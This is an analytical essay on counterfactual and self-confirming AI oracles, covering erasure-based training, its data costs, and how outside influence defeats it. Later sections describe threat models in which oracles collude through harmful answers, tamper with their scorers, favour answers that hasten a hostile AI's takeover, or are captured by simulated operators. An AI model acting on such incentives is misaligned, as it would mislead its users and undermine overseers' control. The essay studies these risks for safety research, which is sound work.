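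Even with perfect isolation, the counterfactual oracle could still publish 2.5. After the first erasure, its forecast equals a single outcome, drawn at random from values around 1, which could fall in the cheating range. The oracle would then publish the cheating answer every turn until the next erasure, about ten turns later on average. It would gain nothing by doing so, and the next hidden outcome would almost certainly move its forecast elsewhere, but people who read the answer before then would have no protection from it.

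## What a counterfactual answer leaves out

In Armstrong's simulation, the isolation was perfect and the oracle found the right baseline, but outcomes still averaged 2 when people read its forecast of 1. An oracle can be safe in this way and still disappoint its user. In *Contest*, which announced his competition for good oracle questions, Armstrong conceded that a counterfactual answer might not "mean anything real to us", because it is about a world we don't live in.

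### The wrong-world objection

Heitzig turns this concession into an objection. Anyone who asks an oracle a question intends to read the answer, so the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false as soon as they ask. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the oracle has described a situation the reader won't be in.

In his startup example, a startup has a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, so a counterfactual oracle answers 0.4. Under Heitzig's reaction function, the chance falls to about 0.31 once the founder and her investors have read that figure. Suppose the founder will leave her job only if the chance is at least one in three. She reads 0.4 and resigns, taking a risk she would have refused had she known the true chance.

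Asking again doesn't solve the problem. An erasure would hide the new answer, but everyone has already read the old one, so the baseline for the second question is 0.31. If people respond only to the latest figure, the answers to later questions will be 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14, approaching the self-confirming answer of 0.1. A founder who keeps asking until the answer stops changing has turned her counterfactual oracle into a self-confirming one. Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen once somebody has read the answer, and would have the oracle report a set of values instead of choosing one.

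*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the Scientist AI programme, defends counterfactual questions by arguing that they only have to be internally consistent and need not match the actual world. This seems right, since an engineer can sensibly ask how a bridge would behave in an earthquake that hasn't happened. But this defence shows only that the founder's question has an answer. She still needs to know her chances in the world where her investors have read that answer.

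The paper also notes that the probability of A given B is undefined if B has a probability of zero, because it equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). If an oracle has learned from its data that people always read its forecasts, the premise that nobody reads this one contradicts that data, and any answer could look valid. Armstrong's real erasures avoid this problem because they make the premise sometimes true.

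### When the baseline is the useful answer

The objection is much weaker when the user wants to prevent the outcome. In the dam example, the dam fails if the published risk is below 0.5 and holds otherwise, so a self-confirming oracle has no truthful answer. If nobody would repair the dam without a forecast, the counterfactual oracle gives a risk of 1, the engineers repair the dam, and it holds. The forecast is false in the engineers' world, but they got the outcome they wanted.

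The same thing can happen with less extreme numbers. Suppose a dam has a 30% chance of failing if nobody acts and a 1% chance after a repair. A failure would cost £50 million and the repair costs £1 million, so the repair saves £14.5 million in expected losses. An owner who reads 0.3 will order the repair, and the risk will drop to 0.01. If the oracle publishes 0.01 instead, an owner who takes this to mean that the dam is sound will leave it alone, and the risk will be 0.3. (An owner who realised that the figure already allowed for a repair might go ahead, which would make 0.01 self-confirming, but she would have to work out for herself why the dam needed one.)

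This owner needs both the baseline and the 1%, which is a forecast for a world in which she acts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows such questions, because the premise can include somebody taking a predefined mitigating action. If the erasures are real, she would have to carry out the repair after some of them so that the oracle could learn the effect of repairs.

Users can sometimes correct the answer themselves. After enough published forecasts of 0.4, the charity's accountant can see from the records that half of the appeals succeed, and budget for that. The correction works as long as donors don't hear of it, because publishing 0.5 would raise the chance again, to 0.55. It also requires many similar past cases, which the founder of a single startup doesn't have.

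Other users need only a ranking. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle has answered. In their counterfactual experiment, publishing the baselines raises profits by 30%. Every forecast except the zero is then wrong, but an investor who reads all 26 will still pick the most profitable company. The worst questions by this standard are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely.

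### Which questions an oracle can learn to answer

The automatic scorer must settle the question without anyone's help, so the user has to specify it fully, and a precise question may not be the one the user cares about. One contest entrant had been a forecaster in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that once asked whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Most forecasters thought lasting peace was unlikely and gave a low probability. The countries signed a treaty that broke down two days later, so those forecasters scored badly. An oracle that predicted the short-lived treaty would have scored well, but its high probability could have misled anyone who wanted to know whether peace would last. If the question is vaguer, such as whether the user will consider a country "safe", the oracle has to predict the user's future opinions.

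The scoring system also has to survive the event being predicted. Dai proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict future newspaper articles, partly to get early warning of disasters. He noted that it could not predict a disaster severe enough to disable the oracle or its scoring system, and might therefore give a false sense of security. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe earthquake next year, and half of such earthquakes would destroy the scoring system. Out of every 100 erased episodes, the oracle would be scored in 95 on average, and 5 of those would include an earthquake. The forecast with the best expected score is therefore about 5%, roughly half the real risk. If every such earthquake destroyed the scoring system, the best forecast would be zero.

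Dai saw the same gap in a proposal to predict crimes, since a successful attack on the oracle would keep its prediction from being scored. Another reader suggested giving the oracle its reward at once, as if the attack had happened, and adjusting it later if the scorer survived. Dai thought this might work for an oracle programmed directly to care about its reward, but that one trained by machine learning would learn only from cases where the scorer survived. The discussion led him to a partial remedy for situations where attacks sometimes fail. The oracle can learn to predict failed attacks, and its users can treat such a prediction as a warning that the real attack might succeed.

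When the question is about an action, such as a medical treatment, somebody still has to take the action after some of the erasures. Armstrong's plan for choosing among a million AI safety projects includes such a commitment. The oracle is asked which team would most consistently beat a random rival. If the funder never sees the answer, the funder picks two teams at random, supports both for a year and compares them. This is costly, because the funder would not have chosen most teams picked at random. The team that the oracle named will also be one of the two only about twice in a million erasures. A predictor that learns from descriptions of the teams could still learn something from every pair.

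Mathematical questions avoid nearly all of these difficulties. Several entrants suggested asking for proofs of hard theorems, which a program can check within minutes. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on who has read it, so the answer holds whether or not anyone sees it. The erasures are still useful because they remove any reward for writing a proof that influences its readers.

### The price in data

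A contributor to the discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* calls the erased episodes "training" and the others "use". With a 1% chance of erasure, 1,000 questions yield only about 10 training episodes.

In the charity's case, ten scored answers give the oracle little to learn from. If it knows nothing else about the charity and uses them to estimate the baseline of 0.4, its estimate will typically be off by about 0.15. It needs 96 scored answers to bring the typical error down to 0.05.

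| Chance of erasure | Scored answers per 1,000 questions | Answers the user can read | Questions needed for a typical error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 999 | 96,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 990 | 9,600 |
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 960 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 192 |

Even a capable system, which needs fewer examples, can't learn from a score it hardly ever receives. One entrant proposed generating a random text after each erasure and rewarding the oracle only if the text was a correct answer and matched the oracle's prediction. A particular correct answer 20 bits long would come up about once in a million erasures, so a system that learns by trial and error would almost never be rewarded.

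Distant outcomes make the shortage worse. Suppose a company asks every week what its share price will be in a year. The first erasure comes after about two years on average, and the first score a year after that. The company must stop asking while it waits, because a later forecast on the same subject could affect the price used for scoring. On average it gets 99 weekly forecasts and then none for a year, so it has no oracle about a third of the time.

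The company can't avoid this by erasing only the answers to unimportant questions. The argument for random selection in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* depends on the training episodes resembling the other episodes, so some of the erased answers will be to very important questions. In one case out of a hundred, the owner of a failing dam will get no warning, although the protected memory contains a forecast that the dam will fail. She would have good reason to break into the memory, and if the oracle predicted that she would, it could no longer assume that its answer would stay hidden.

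### Do people behave normally after an erasure?

The baseline describes what people do when the oracle's answer is missing. If they do something unusual, the oracle will learn to predict the results of that behaviour, and will give that prediction even when people can see its answer.

Money is one way this can happen. A participant in the discussion under *Contest* suggested that people who sell forecasts could buy "erasure insurance", which would be cheap because erasures are rare, and use it to compensate their clients. Suppose the charity buys such a policy, receives £10,000 after each erasure and spends it on advertising the appeal, raising the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5. The oracle will then learn to answer 0.5. That is the correct forecast for an appeal with no forecast and an extra £10,000 of advertising, which is not the appeal the charity wanted to know about.

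Donors may also react to the absence of a forecast. If they have seen one with every appeal for years, they may suspect that the charity is hiding a bad one. They would then behave differently from donors who had never heard of the oracle, and the oracle would be scored on the suspicious donors' behaviour. The charity could reduce this effect by announcing that a random device had hidden the forecast. Frequent erasures would also help, since donors would get used to them, but the charity would have to go without a forecast more often.

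Some users would deliberately act differently after an erasure. Armstrong's funder supports two random teams after an erasure so that the oracle's answer is informative on the other occasions. Another participant in the contest wanted to use the insurance money to buy the user far more power than usual after an erasure, enough even to affect physics experiments around the world. Such commitments widen the range of questions an oracle can answer, but they also make the baseline less like ordinary life, so a user who reads the answer has to remember exactly what was planned for an erasure.

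### What the question contest produced

Armstrong announced the prizes almost a year later. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best ideas for the counterfactual oracle used it to automate or speed up difficult human work, by having it predict what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. Dai won the $350 prize for suggestions of this kind. A user called cousin_it won $150, the largest of the smaller awards, for finding a flaw in using oracles whose prediction periods overlap.

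One of Dai's ideas was to ask the oracle for the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, during some future period. After an erasure, a machine-learning model would measure how closely the predicted posts resembled the ones that readers had voted to the top. The wrong-world objection hardly applies here, because a good argument is still good when people read it early, and it doesn't matter if the predicted post never appears because the oracle has already supplied it.

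The idea depends on researchers continuing to write during the hidden periods, and writing as well as before. If they come to rely on the oracle, the forum may become quiet or its writers may get out of practice, and the oracle will learn to predict weaker posts. The oracle also gets very little data, since with one question a month and a 1% chance of erasure, it would be scored about once every eight years. And the score rewards resemblance to popular posts, whether their results are sound or mistaken.

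In another submission, "Debate prep", a political campaign asks for the transcript of a coming debate. It uses the transcript to prepare its candidate, then keeps asking and preparing until the candidate consistently wins or an erasure occurs. The campaign reads each prediction to make it false. Each new transcript reflects the preparation so far, just as the founder's second answer reflected her first. If the candidate finally reads a transcript and changes nothing, that transcript is also a forecast of the real debate, provided that the opponent doesn't hear of it.

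Over twenty rounds, the chance of at least one erasure would be 18%. If one happened, the candidate would have to enter the debate with only the preparation she had done by then. If the campaign reacted by hiring extra coaches, the oracle would learn to predict how coached candidates debate, and its published transcripts would make an uncoached candidate look better prepared than she was.

A third entrant tried to prevent such reactions by hiding the erasure. The oracle chooses a message and a time, and an automatic system delivers the message at that time unless there is an erasure. Nobody learns whether there was an erasure until the episode ends, when the users enter the message they wish they had received and the time they wish it had come. A laboratory could use this to get an alert when a research project was about to become dangerous or stop being worthwhile. Until the alert arrives,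 the researchers hear nothing whether or not there is an erasure, so the predicted world and the real one are the same up to that moment. The researchers also keep any useful results they have obtained by then, which a warning at the start might have prevented them from getting.

But researchers also learn something when the oracle sends no alert. Suppose that 20% of projects become dangerous, that the oracle always predicts this correctly, and that the chance of erasure is 1%. If a project ends without an alert, the chance that it was dangerous is only about 1 in 400, and researchers who know this may stop checking for themselves. After an erasure they see no alert either, so they are just as relaxed, although the risk is still 20%. The oracle therefore learns from reassured researchers, who may notice a danger later than researchers with no oracle would. With a 20% chance of erasure, silence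 would be less reassuring, because the risk would be about 1 in 21, but the laboratory would miss one alert in five.

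## How outside influence can defeat erasure

Erasure is supposed to work because a hidden answer can't affect the outcome or the system that scores the answer. Other oracles, a corruptible scorer or a hostile party that controls the records can each make that assumption false. Some of these change what the oracle predicts but leave it honest, while others give it a reason to mislead people.

### Asking a second oracle

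In the experiment with 26 companies, company 20 makes a profit of 6 if nobody sees a forecast, and 4.2 + 0.6p if a forecast of p is public. If the random draw hides the first oracle's answer, the owner may still want a forecast and ask a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the first oracle may anticipate the second question. It will then predict the profit when only its own answer is hidden, E(F | E1), but the owner wanted the profit with no forecast at all, E(F | E1, E2), where E1 and E2 are the erasures of the two answers.

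The second oracle answers 6, and publishing that raises the profit to 7.8. If the second answer also has a 1% chance of erasure, the first oracle's best answer is

0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.78.

The owner reads that figure the 99 times in 100 when the first answer isn't hidden. If the owner is willing to try a third oracle, the first one answers about 8.9, and with a fourth, about 9.5. The first answer gets closer to 10.5, the self-confirming answer, as the number of oracles in reserve grows.

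The owner gains almost nothing from a second oracle. It cuts the chance of going without a forecast from 1% to 0.01%, but a lower chance of erasure would have done the same without disturbing the baseline. The owner can avoid this problem by waiting for the outcome before asking again. *Contest* required entrants who wanted several oracles on one problem to justify using them.

People may not follow such a rule. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein expect operators to want an answer to every question and to rephrase or split up any that go unanswered. Answers to related questions can also reveal a hidden answer. If the charity hides the forecast for its appeal but publishes one for next year's spending, donors can use the published forecast to work out roughly what the hidden one is.

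Outside influence can do more damage when the oracle predicts text. Suppose that after an erasure the writers on a research forum ask another copy of the oracle to draft their posts. The first oracle is then predicting what a copy of itself will write. It has no baseline to find because, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a model that believes it is predicting its own output can treat almost any output as a valid prediction.

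These problems affect only erasure. Users of a self-confirming oracle read every answer, so they don't need to replace a missing one, and the answers aren't meant to describe a world without forecasts.

### Oracles with different owners

An owner who follows the rule still can't control other people's oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer, but its prediction still accounts for people reading the other oracle's answer.

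Suppose two banks publish forecasts of the same share price. With no forecast, the price will be £100. If traders can read one or both forecasts, it will be

50 + 0.6 × (average public forecast).

Each bank hides its own forecast 1% of the time, using its own random draw. Both oracles start at £100. When bank A hides its forecast, bank B's is nearly always public and lifts the price to £110, so A's oracle learns to say about 110. B's oracle then learns from the effect of that forecast and moves to about 116. They settle where both give the same figure x:

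x = 0.99 × (50 + 0.6x) + 0.01 × 100, so x ≈ 124.4.

The self-confirming price is £125.

| Chance of erasure at each bank | Forecast with separate draws | Forecast with one shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £124.4 | £100 |
| 10% | £119.6 | £100 |
| 50% | £107.1 | £100 |

The proof still holds for each oracle separately. Neither can improve its own score by influencing traders, and neither has an incentive to exaggerate. Each accurately predicts a world in which only its own forecast is missing, but together they give almost exactly the answer that erasure was meant to avoid.

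Research on performative prediction suggests that this drift isn't specific to these numbers. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies several predictors that jointly shape the data they learn from. Its stable equilibria and Nash equilibria are the group versions of stable and optimal predictions, respectively. For the two banks, the two kinds of equilibrium coincide because neither forecast affects the data used to score it. Narang and colleagues show that repeated retraining finds stable equilibria under mild assumptions.

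*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of navigation apps, whose recommendations together determine everyone's journey time. It measures each learner's regret, which is how much worse the learner did than the best single model in hindsight. If average regret is low, a combination of models drawn at random from the learners' joint history is close to stable. But not every process settles, and *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) covers behaviour ranging from stability to chaos. None of this work concerns erasure, but a counterfactual oracle surrounded by others is in much the same position as one of these predictors.

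A reader of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* noticed the problem and saw that the owners could solve it by all using the same random draw. With a shared 1% draw, both banks' forecasts are hidden on one day in 100. With separate 1% draws, each bank could limit its learning to days when both forecasts happened to be hidden, but that is only one day in 10,000.

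Getting rivals to cooperate would be difficult, because a bank that broke the agreement on a day when every other forecast was hidden would have the only forecast in the market. The owners would also have to decide who needs to take part. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a model in which only predictors linked in a network affect each other's data, so unconnected oracles could presumably use separate draws, but nearly everyone in a financial market is connected. It is also unclear what counts as an oracle, since many ordinary systems make predictions, and people can create a price bubble without technical help.

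Rubi and Johannes don't think it would help to have each oracle predict a world in which it doesn't exist. If there are *n* such oracles, each predicts a world that contains the other *n* − 1. Even a lone oracle would predict that people who wanted an answer would build a replacement, which would make the same prediction about its own replacement, and so on. Having the oracle predict a world in which nobody can build one would stop the regress, but they know of no way to train for this, and such a world might be too unlike ours to be informative. They also consider replacing the oracle, in the imagined world, with a simple system that gives fixed predictions. If the simple system always predicted £100, the banks' oracles would both predict £110, which is a single definite answer but not the baseline.

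### Deals between oracles

The banks' oracles had no reason to mislead anyone, but they would have one if a published answer from one oracle could earn the other a perfect score. Armstrong described such a case with two counterfactual oracles whose erasures are independent. Each can give an honest answer or a harmful one. If people read a harmful answer, they build a hostile AI, which then makes the outcome match any harmful answer from the other oracle that was erased before anyone read it.

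Suppose the maximum reward is 1. An honest answer earns 0 if a hostile AI controls the outcome and otherwise averages 0.8, because the future is uncertain. A harmful answer earns 1 if a hostile AI makes the outcome match it and 0 otherwise. With a 1% chance of erasure, an oracle's average reward in its scored episodes is as follows.

| This oracle's answer | Other oracle honest | Other oracle harmful |
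|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0.99 |

If both oracles are honest, neither gains by switching alone. The same is true if both are harmful, but then both get more reward. A counterfactual oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it loses nothing by causing harm in that case. It can therefore help the other oracle when its own answer is read, in return for help when its own answer is erased.

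Whether two oracles both choose the harmful answer depends on how they make decisions. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its own choice will cause. Armstrong expects that two oracles that follow this theory would not strike a deal, because neither can cause the other to give the harmful answer. But some theorists hold that a player in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent, because the player's own cooperation is evidence that the opponent will cooperate too. Oesterheld explains that Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. Two oracles that reasoned this way could both choose the harmful answer without communicating.

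Making one's own oracle a causal reasoner isn't enough, because the other oracle might commit itself to the harmful answer. A causal oracle that found this out would compare 0.99 with 0.008 and give the harmful answer too.

Armstrong proposed an oracle that rejects all such deals, good or bad. It first supposes that it, along with anything that reasons exactly as it does, will give a default answer such as a blank, and works out how the other oracle would respond. A blank answer creates no hostile AI, so the other oracle would earn 0 by being harmful and 0.8 by being honest, and it will be honest. The first oracle then treats that response as fixed and picks its own best answer, which is also honest.

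This works only if the other oracle responds to incentives. If it will give the harmful answer whatever happens, the second step also leads to the harmful answer. The other oracle therefore benefits from appearing unwilling to change its answer, and the first oracle has to recognise when that appearance is false.

The method also makes forecasts less accurate. In the share-price case, bank A's oracle would assume that its own output is blank and that B's oracle therefore forecasts £100, and would then answer £110. If B's oracle foresees this, it forecasts £116, and when A's forecast is hidden the price is about £120, not £110. Armstrong accepted errors of this kind in return for an oracle that refuses to deal. He also warned that such an oracle would try to design a successor without the restriction, so developers would have to make sure that the restriction survived any later optimisation.

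Self-confirming oracles can also collude, and in a simpler way. They earn their reward in the world where people read their answers, so even causal reasoners can combine successive answers, as with the low-bandwidth design.

In the model, harmful answers exist, people act on them, and a hostile AI can take control before the score is final. Each of these assumptions is more doubtful when answers are short and outcomes arrive within minutes. Still, the model shows that incentives can be linked even when erasures are independent.

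### A later AI as the partner

In Armstrong's contest, cousin_it won a prize for pointing out a flaw that needs only one oracle at the start. When the oracle's answer is erased, its score depends on an outcome that isn't known until later. A hostile AI might come to power in the meantime for unrelated reasons, and it could give the oracle a perfect score if the hidden answer would have led people to build such an AI sooner. That possibility could give the oracle a reason to choose such an answer. Because the oracle answers before the draw that decides whether to erase its answer, it would give the same answer when people were going to read it.

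For this to work, the later AI must be willing to spend effort in a world where nobody read the answer, to help its counterpart in a world where people did. Not every AI would have this kind of willingness, which philosophers discuss using a thought experiment called "counterfactual mugging". In the standard version, a stranger tosses a coin and it comes up tails. He asks you for £100 and explains that if it had come up heads, he would have given you £10,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay on tails.

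The process also requires some chance that a hostile AI will arise during the wait even if the oracle stays silent. It can therefore make such an AI arrive sooner but can't create the danger where none existed, whereas a deal between two oracles running at once can.

This influence can reach further back in time when oracles' waiting periods overlap. Suppose a hostile AI will arise in December, and an oracle that answered in January is waiting for a result at the end of the year. The oracle's answer could cause the AI to arise in the spring instead. A second oracle, which answered the previous June and is waiting for a result this June, would then also have a hostile AI arise during its wait, so the same reasoning applies to it. With enough overlapping oracles, the influence could pass back over decades.

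Armstrong and cousin_it discussed several ways to break the chain:

- Score each oracle only if every other oracle that answers during its wait is hidden too.
- Ask only about the next few minutes, which leaves a hostile AI little time to take control.
- Agree on a date that no oracle's wait may cross.
- After an erasure, stop using oracles until the result is in. Published answers end their episodes at once, so only hidden ones create a wait that others could overlap.

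The last is the easiest, but it protects an owner only if every other oracle owner follows it too. Armstrong also suggested rewarding the oracle continuously over a long wait, giving the most weight to early predictions, and cancelling the whole reward if anyone shuts the oracle down. An AI that appeared late could offer only the small remainder, and the oracle would risk losing everything it had already earned by accepting.

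### Attacks on the scorer

Even with no other AI involved, a hidden answer must still go to the machine that scores it. Turner objected that the oracle might tamper with that machine.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between a system corrupting its reward function and corrupting the information that goes into it. In the charity's case, the first means changing the formula that compares the forecast with the result, and the second means falsifying the result. Everitt and colleagues propose design principles that together remove the incentive for both.

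The format of the answer determines how often an attack must work to improve the oracle's expected score. An honest forecast of 0.4 gives the charity's oracle an expected squared error of 0.24. If the scorer assigns the worst possible error, 1, to anything it can't read as a probability, an attack sent in place of a forecast lowers the expected error only if it works more than 76% of the time. But if the oracle can attach the attack to an honest forecast without penalty, any chance of success lowers the expected error.

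A narrow answer format helps a good deal because engineers can test the scorer on every possible answer. If the oracle may answer only in whole percentages, for example, there are 101 answers to test. Engineers can't do this for long texts, such as Dai's predicted forum posts. Dai conceded that the oracle might attack the model that scored those posts, in which case a simpler measure would be safer.

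Since the oracle doesn't know which answers will be erased, people would see most of its attempts. Whether they recognised them is another matter.

Dai conceded to Turner in stages. He first distinguished a system that tries to reduce the number the scorer computes from one that tries to reduce the actual distance between its answer and the outcome. The two behave identically in any episode without tampering, so developers can't distinguish them by their scores, but only the first would attack the scorer. He thought that getting the second kind would answer the objection. Then he noticed that the second kind, if it escaped its box, could also reduce the distance by changing the outcome. Developers would need a system that reduces the actual distance while ignoring any influence it has on the outcome. He called this a "rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training could produce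 it.

Any oracle with an automatic scorer could make the same attack, including a self-confirming one, which can work on its readers as well.

### When the records are in hostile hands

Dai's post describes two cases in which a scorer works perfectly but still rewards a dangerous answer. In the first, the oracle predicts that a hostile agent, such as an unfriendly government or an AI with goals of its own, will gain control of the oracle's training signal. The answer with the best expected score then depends on what that agent will record, and users may read that answer.

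For a simple probability the effect is small. Suppose there is a 2% chance that such an agent will control the charity's records and enter "success" regardless of what happened. The oracle's best answer rises from 0.4 to

0.98 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.412.

Open-ended questions are far more vulnerable. Suppose the oracle must predict a text exactly, and its best honest guess has one chance in 1,000 of being right. If the hostile agent is certain to record one particular text after a takeover, that text has about a 2% chance of matching, twenty times that of the honest guess. The oracle will therefore give that text to everyone who asks, even though it assigns a takeover a very low probability.

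Nobody reads the answer in the erased episode, so the hostile agent must benefit in some other way. It might reason across worlds, like the later AI above. It could also benefit in a much more ordinary way if the oracle keeps learning, because a false record trains the oracle to give a similar answer next time, when people will probably read it. This requires no foresight from the oracle and no reasoning across worlds from anyone.

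Users may ask for hostile text without the oracle having to introduce it. If an oracle predicts future newspapers and a hostile AI would be writing them, an accurate prediction reproduces that AI's text. When the oracle's answer is a random sample of what might appear, the chance of reading such a text is about the same as the chance that a hostile AI takes over during the hidden period. That chance could be higher than it looks if researchers rely on oracles for their work on AI safety, because they go without that help when the answers are hidden. cousin_it concluded from this that nobody should use oracles that can give long answers. Dai found that too categorical, since such an oracle might still be the best option in some circumstances.

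Any oracle that learns from recorded outcomes has this weakness, whether or not its answers are hidden. The weakness is more direct in a self-confirming oracle, because people read the answer in the same world where the hostile agent controls the score. Short waits and narrow answers reduce the risk for both kinds of oracle, as would comparing records kept by independent people.

### An oracle that thinks it is in a simulation

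In Dai's second case, which requires no hostile agent on Earth, the oracle comes to believe that it is probably inside a simulation whose operators will change its training signal at a particular moment. It chooses its answer to score well under the changed signal. The real oracle has the same evidence and reasoning, so it gives the same answer, which helps the simulation's operators take control in the real world.

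The simulation has no physical connection to the charity and affects the oracle's answer only through the oracle's beliefs about where it is. Suppose the oracle assigns a 90% probability to being in a simulation whose operators will record "success" for this appeal. Its best answer is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94, whatever the donors are like. Erasure doesn't help, because the operators can simulate the random draw and the protected memory too.

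*Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses this problem as "anthropic capture". A model's vulnerability depends largely on what it has learned to predict, which the paper calls its "camera". The model might predict any stream of data, anywhere, that matches what it has seen so far, and that stream could come from a simulation. Or it might predict the data that a particular physical process in the real world will collect, in which case simulated data would be irrelevant, however much of it there was. Good scores on past data don't show which of these a model has learned.

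Armstrong suggested telling the oracle to answer as the oracle in this box, at this time, and to give no weight to the possibility that it is simulated. One reader replied that a simulated oracle could receive the same instruction. The assumption that it is not simulated would have to be built into the design before training to have any effect, and ordinary methods of training a large general-purpose model offer no obvious way to do that.

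The worry depends on several unproven assumptions, including that someone could run such simulations and would want to. If these assumptions hold, self-confirming oracles are just as vulnerable as counterfactual ones. A very simple predictor, such as one that averages past outcomes, is immune because it doesn't model where its data come from, but it can't answer the unfamiliar questions people would want a powerful oracle for.

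## Whether training produces a predictor that ignores its own influence

An oracle attacks its scorer or bargains with a later AI only if it looks for ways to raise its score. Developers can't tell from the scoring alone whether a trained model will do this. Training adjusts a model until it scores well on the training questions, but models that have learned different things can all score well on those questions and still behave differently on new ones. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its answer when choosing what to say, and *consequence-aware* if it considers them. They think a blind oracle would be ideal for safety, but doubt that one would arise by default and know of no training process that makes it more likely.

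### Three rules with the same training score

Suppose a developer trains an oracle on records of 1,000 appeals the charity made before it had one. Nobody read a forecast for any of these appeals, so the chance of success was 0.4 whatever the oracle answers now. The oracle could learn to predict what happens when nobody reads its answer. But it could also learn to look for an answer that stays correct after publication, or to choose the answer with the lowest expected error.

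For the old appeals, r(p) = 0.4 whatever the forecast p. The only forecast that matches its own outcome is therefore 0.4, which also minimizes the expected error, 0.24 + (p − 0.4)². The rules give different answers only when the charity publishes a forecast and donors react to it.

| Rule the oracle has learned | Answer for old appeals | First published answer | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
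| Predict as if nobody reads the answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Find an answer that stays correct | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Minimise expected error | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |

Rubi and Johannes describe this problem as underspecification, because the data don't determine which rule the model learns. Training on more old records wouldn't help, nor would testing on records set aside by the developer, because the rules agree on all of them. Christiano was right that no function can fit past data better by influencing events, but that applies to all three rules, so it doesn't exclude any.

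Real erasures provide some of the missing evidence, because they happen at a time when people normally read the oracle's answers. Suppose a model looks for a self-confirming answer and assumes that its answer will be published, since that happens 99% of the time. In an erased episode, it will answer 0.6 when the true chance is 0.4. Its expected squared error will be 0.28 instead of 0.24, and training will correct the mistake.

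Even so, a model that answers 0.4 may not be consequence-blind. It may have learned that people read its answers, and describe the world in which no one reads them only because that earns a score. Rubi and Johannes compare it to someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The person knows the question is about fiction but may still choose an answer that will impress friends.

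Some researchers would prefer an oracle that doesn't know it can affect the world, but this is hard to build. Developers would have to find and remove that knowledge from the model, or censor its training data so thoroughly that the model couldn't work out that it has influence. The model might infer this from a fact as general as "machines can make predictions".

There is some reason to hope that training will produce an oracle that honestly reports its estimate, rather than one that chooses its prediction to maximise its expected score. Suppose an event has two self-confirming probabilities, 0.8 and 0.3. The expected squared errors are 0.16 and 0.21, so the maximiser chooses 0.8. The honest reporter has no preference, and some other factor decides which answer it gives. The two behave identically on historical data, where an honest report gets the best expected score under a proper scoring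 rule. Rubi and Johannes suggest that training may favour the honest reporter because it is simpler. Both oracles must estimate probabilities, but the maximiser must also make a further calculation that did not improve its score in training. The argument seems reasonable, but an honest reporter could still be estimating either the probability if people read its prediction or the probability if nobody does.

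Historical data also can't show whether an oracle optimizes for a forecast's expected accuracy when it makes the forecast, or for the forecast turning out accurate in the end. The difference matters if the oracle can later affect the result. Suppose it gives an appeal a 0.9 chance of success, and the charity then asks which donors to write to first. An oracle optimizing for its earlier forecast to turn out accurate would name the most generous donors, or the least generous if it had forecast 0.1.

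### Self-fulfilling answers without self-knowledge

The blog post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that even if developers managed to build a predictor with no concept of itself, it could still give self-fulfilling answers. It would only need to have a model of the world that includes a machine whose predictions always come true, and to make its forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising it until the parts fit together.

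For the charity's appeal, the first draft might have the machine announce 0.4. Donors would react and raise the chance to 0.5. But the machine is supposed to be reliable, so the predictor changes the announcement to 0.5, which raises the chance to 0.55. Further revisions give 0.575, 0.5875 and so on towards 0.6, where the announcement matches the resulting chance. The predictor reports 0.6, although it has no goal of influencing donors and doesn't represent the machine in the story as itself.

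When a reader of the post asked for a fuller explanation, the author conceded that this might not always happen. Changing the announcement makes one part of the story more plausible but can make another part less so, and a search that accepts only overall improvements might get stuck. Still, a self-fulfilling story is among the most plausible available, so a good search will tend to find one.

*Beam search*, a common search method, would do this quite directly. It keeps many partial stories at once and discards the least plausible as it goes. Suppose it starts with one story for each whole percentage that the machine could announce. It then discards the stories in which the reliable machine turns out to be wrong. In the charity example, only the story with 60% survives. In the bank-run example, the stories with 10%, 60% and 90% all survive, and the choice between them depends on the other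 probabilities the predictor assigns. If it assigns a high probability to the machine announcing disasters, it will favour 90%. Because the predictor is itself the machine, favouring 90% makes the machine tend to announce disasters, as predicted.

A predictor that tries to simulate itself can also end up near a self-confirming answer. The simulated copy simulates another copy, and so on, until one runs out of computing power and crashes. The copy simulating it then predicts a world with no forecast and gets 0.4. The next one up predicts how donors will react to 0.4 and gets 0.5. The tenth prediction is 0.5996. This requires a crash deep in the chain, which could occur if the predictor underestimated its own computing power. If the outermost predictor crashed first, it would give no answer.

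The post suggests asking for a prediction on the assumption that people will ignore the predictor and every other highly reliable predictor, present or future. The user can then ask what will happen if somebody takes a particular action. A reader of Rubi and Johannes proposed a similar premise, in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. That world would give people no reason to build a replacement, and would differ less from ours than one where oracles are impossible. But a premise helps only if the model reasons from it correctly, and nobody can check the answer against a world that never occurs. Rubi and Johannes warn that training on unverifiable questions might favour imagined worlds that are easy to predict over accurate ones.

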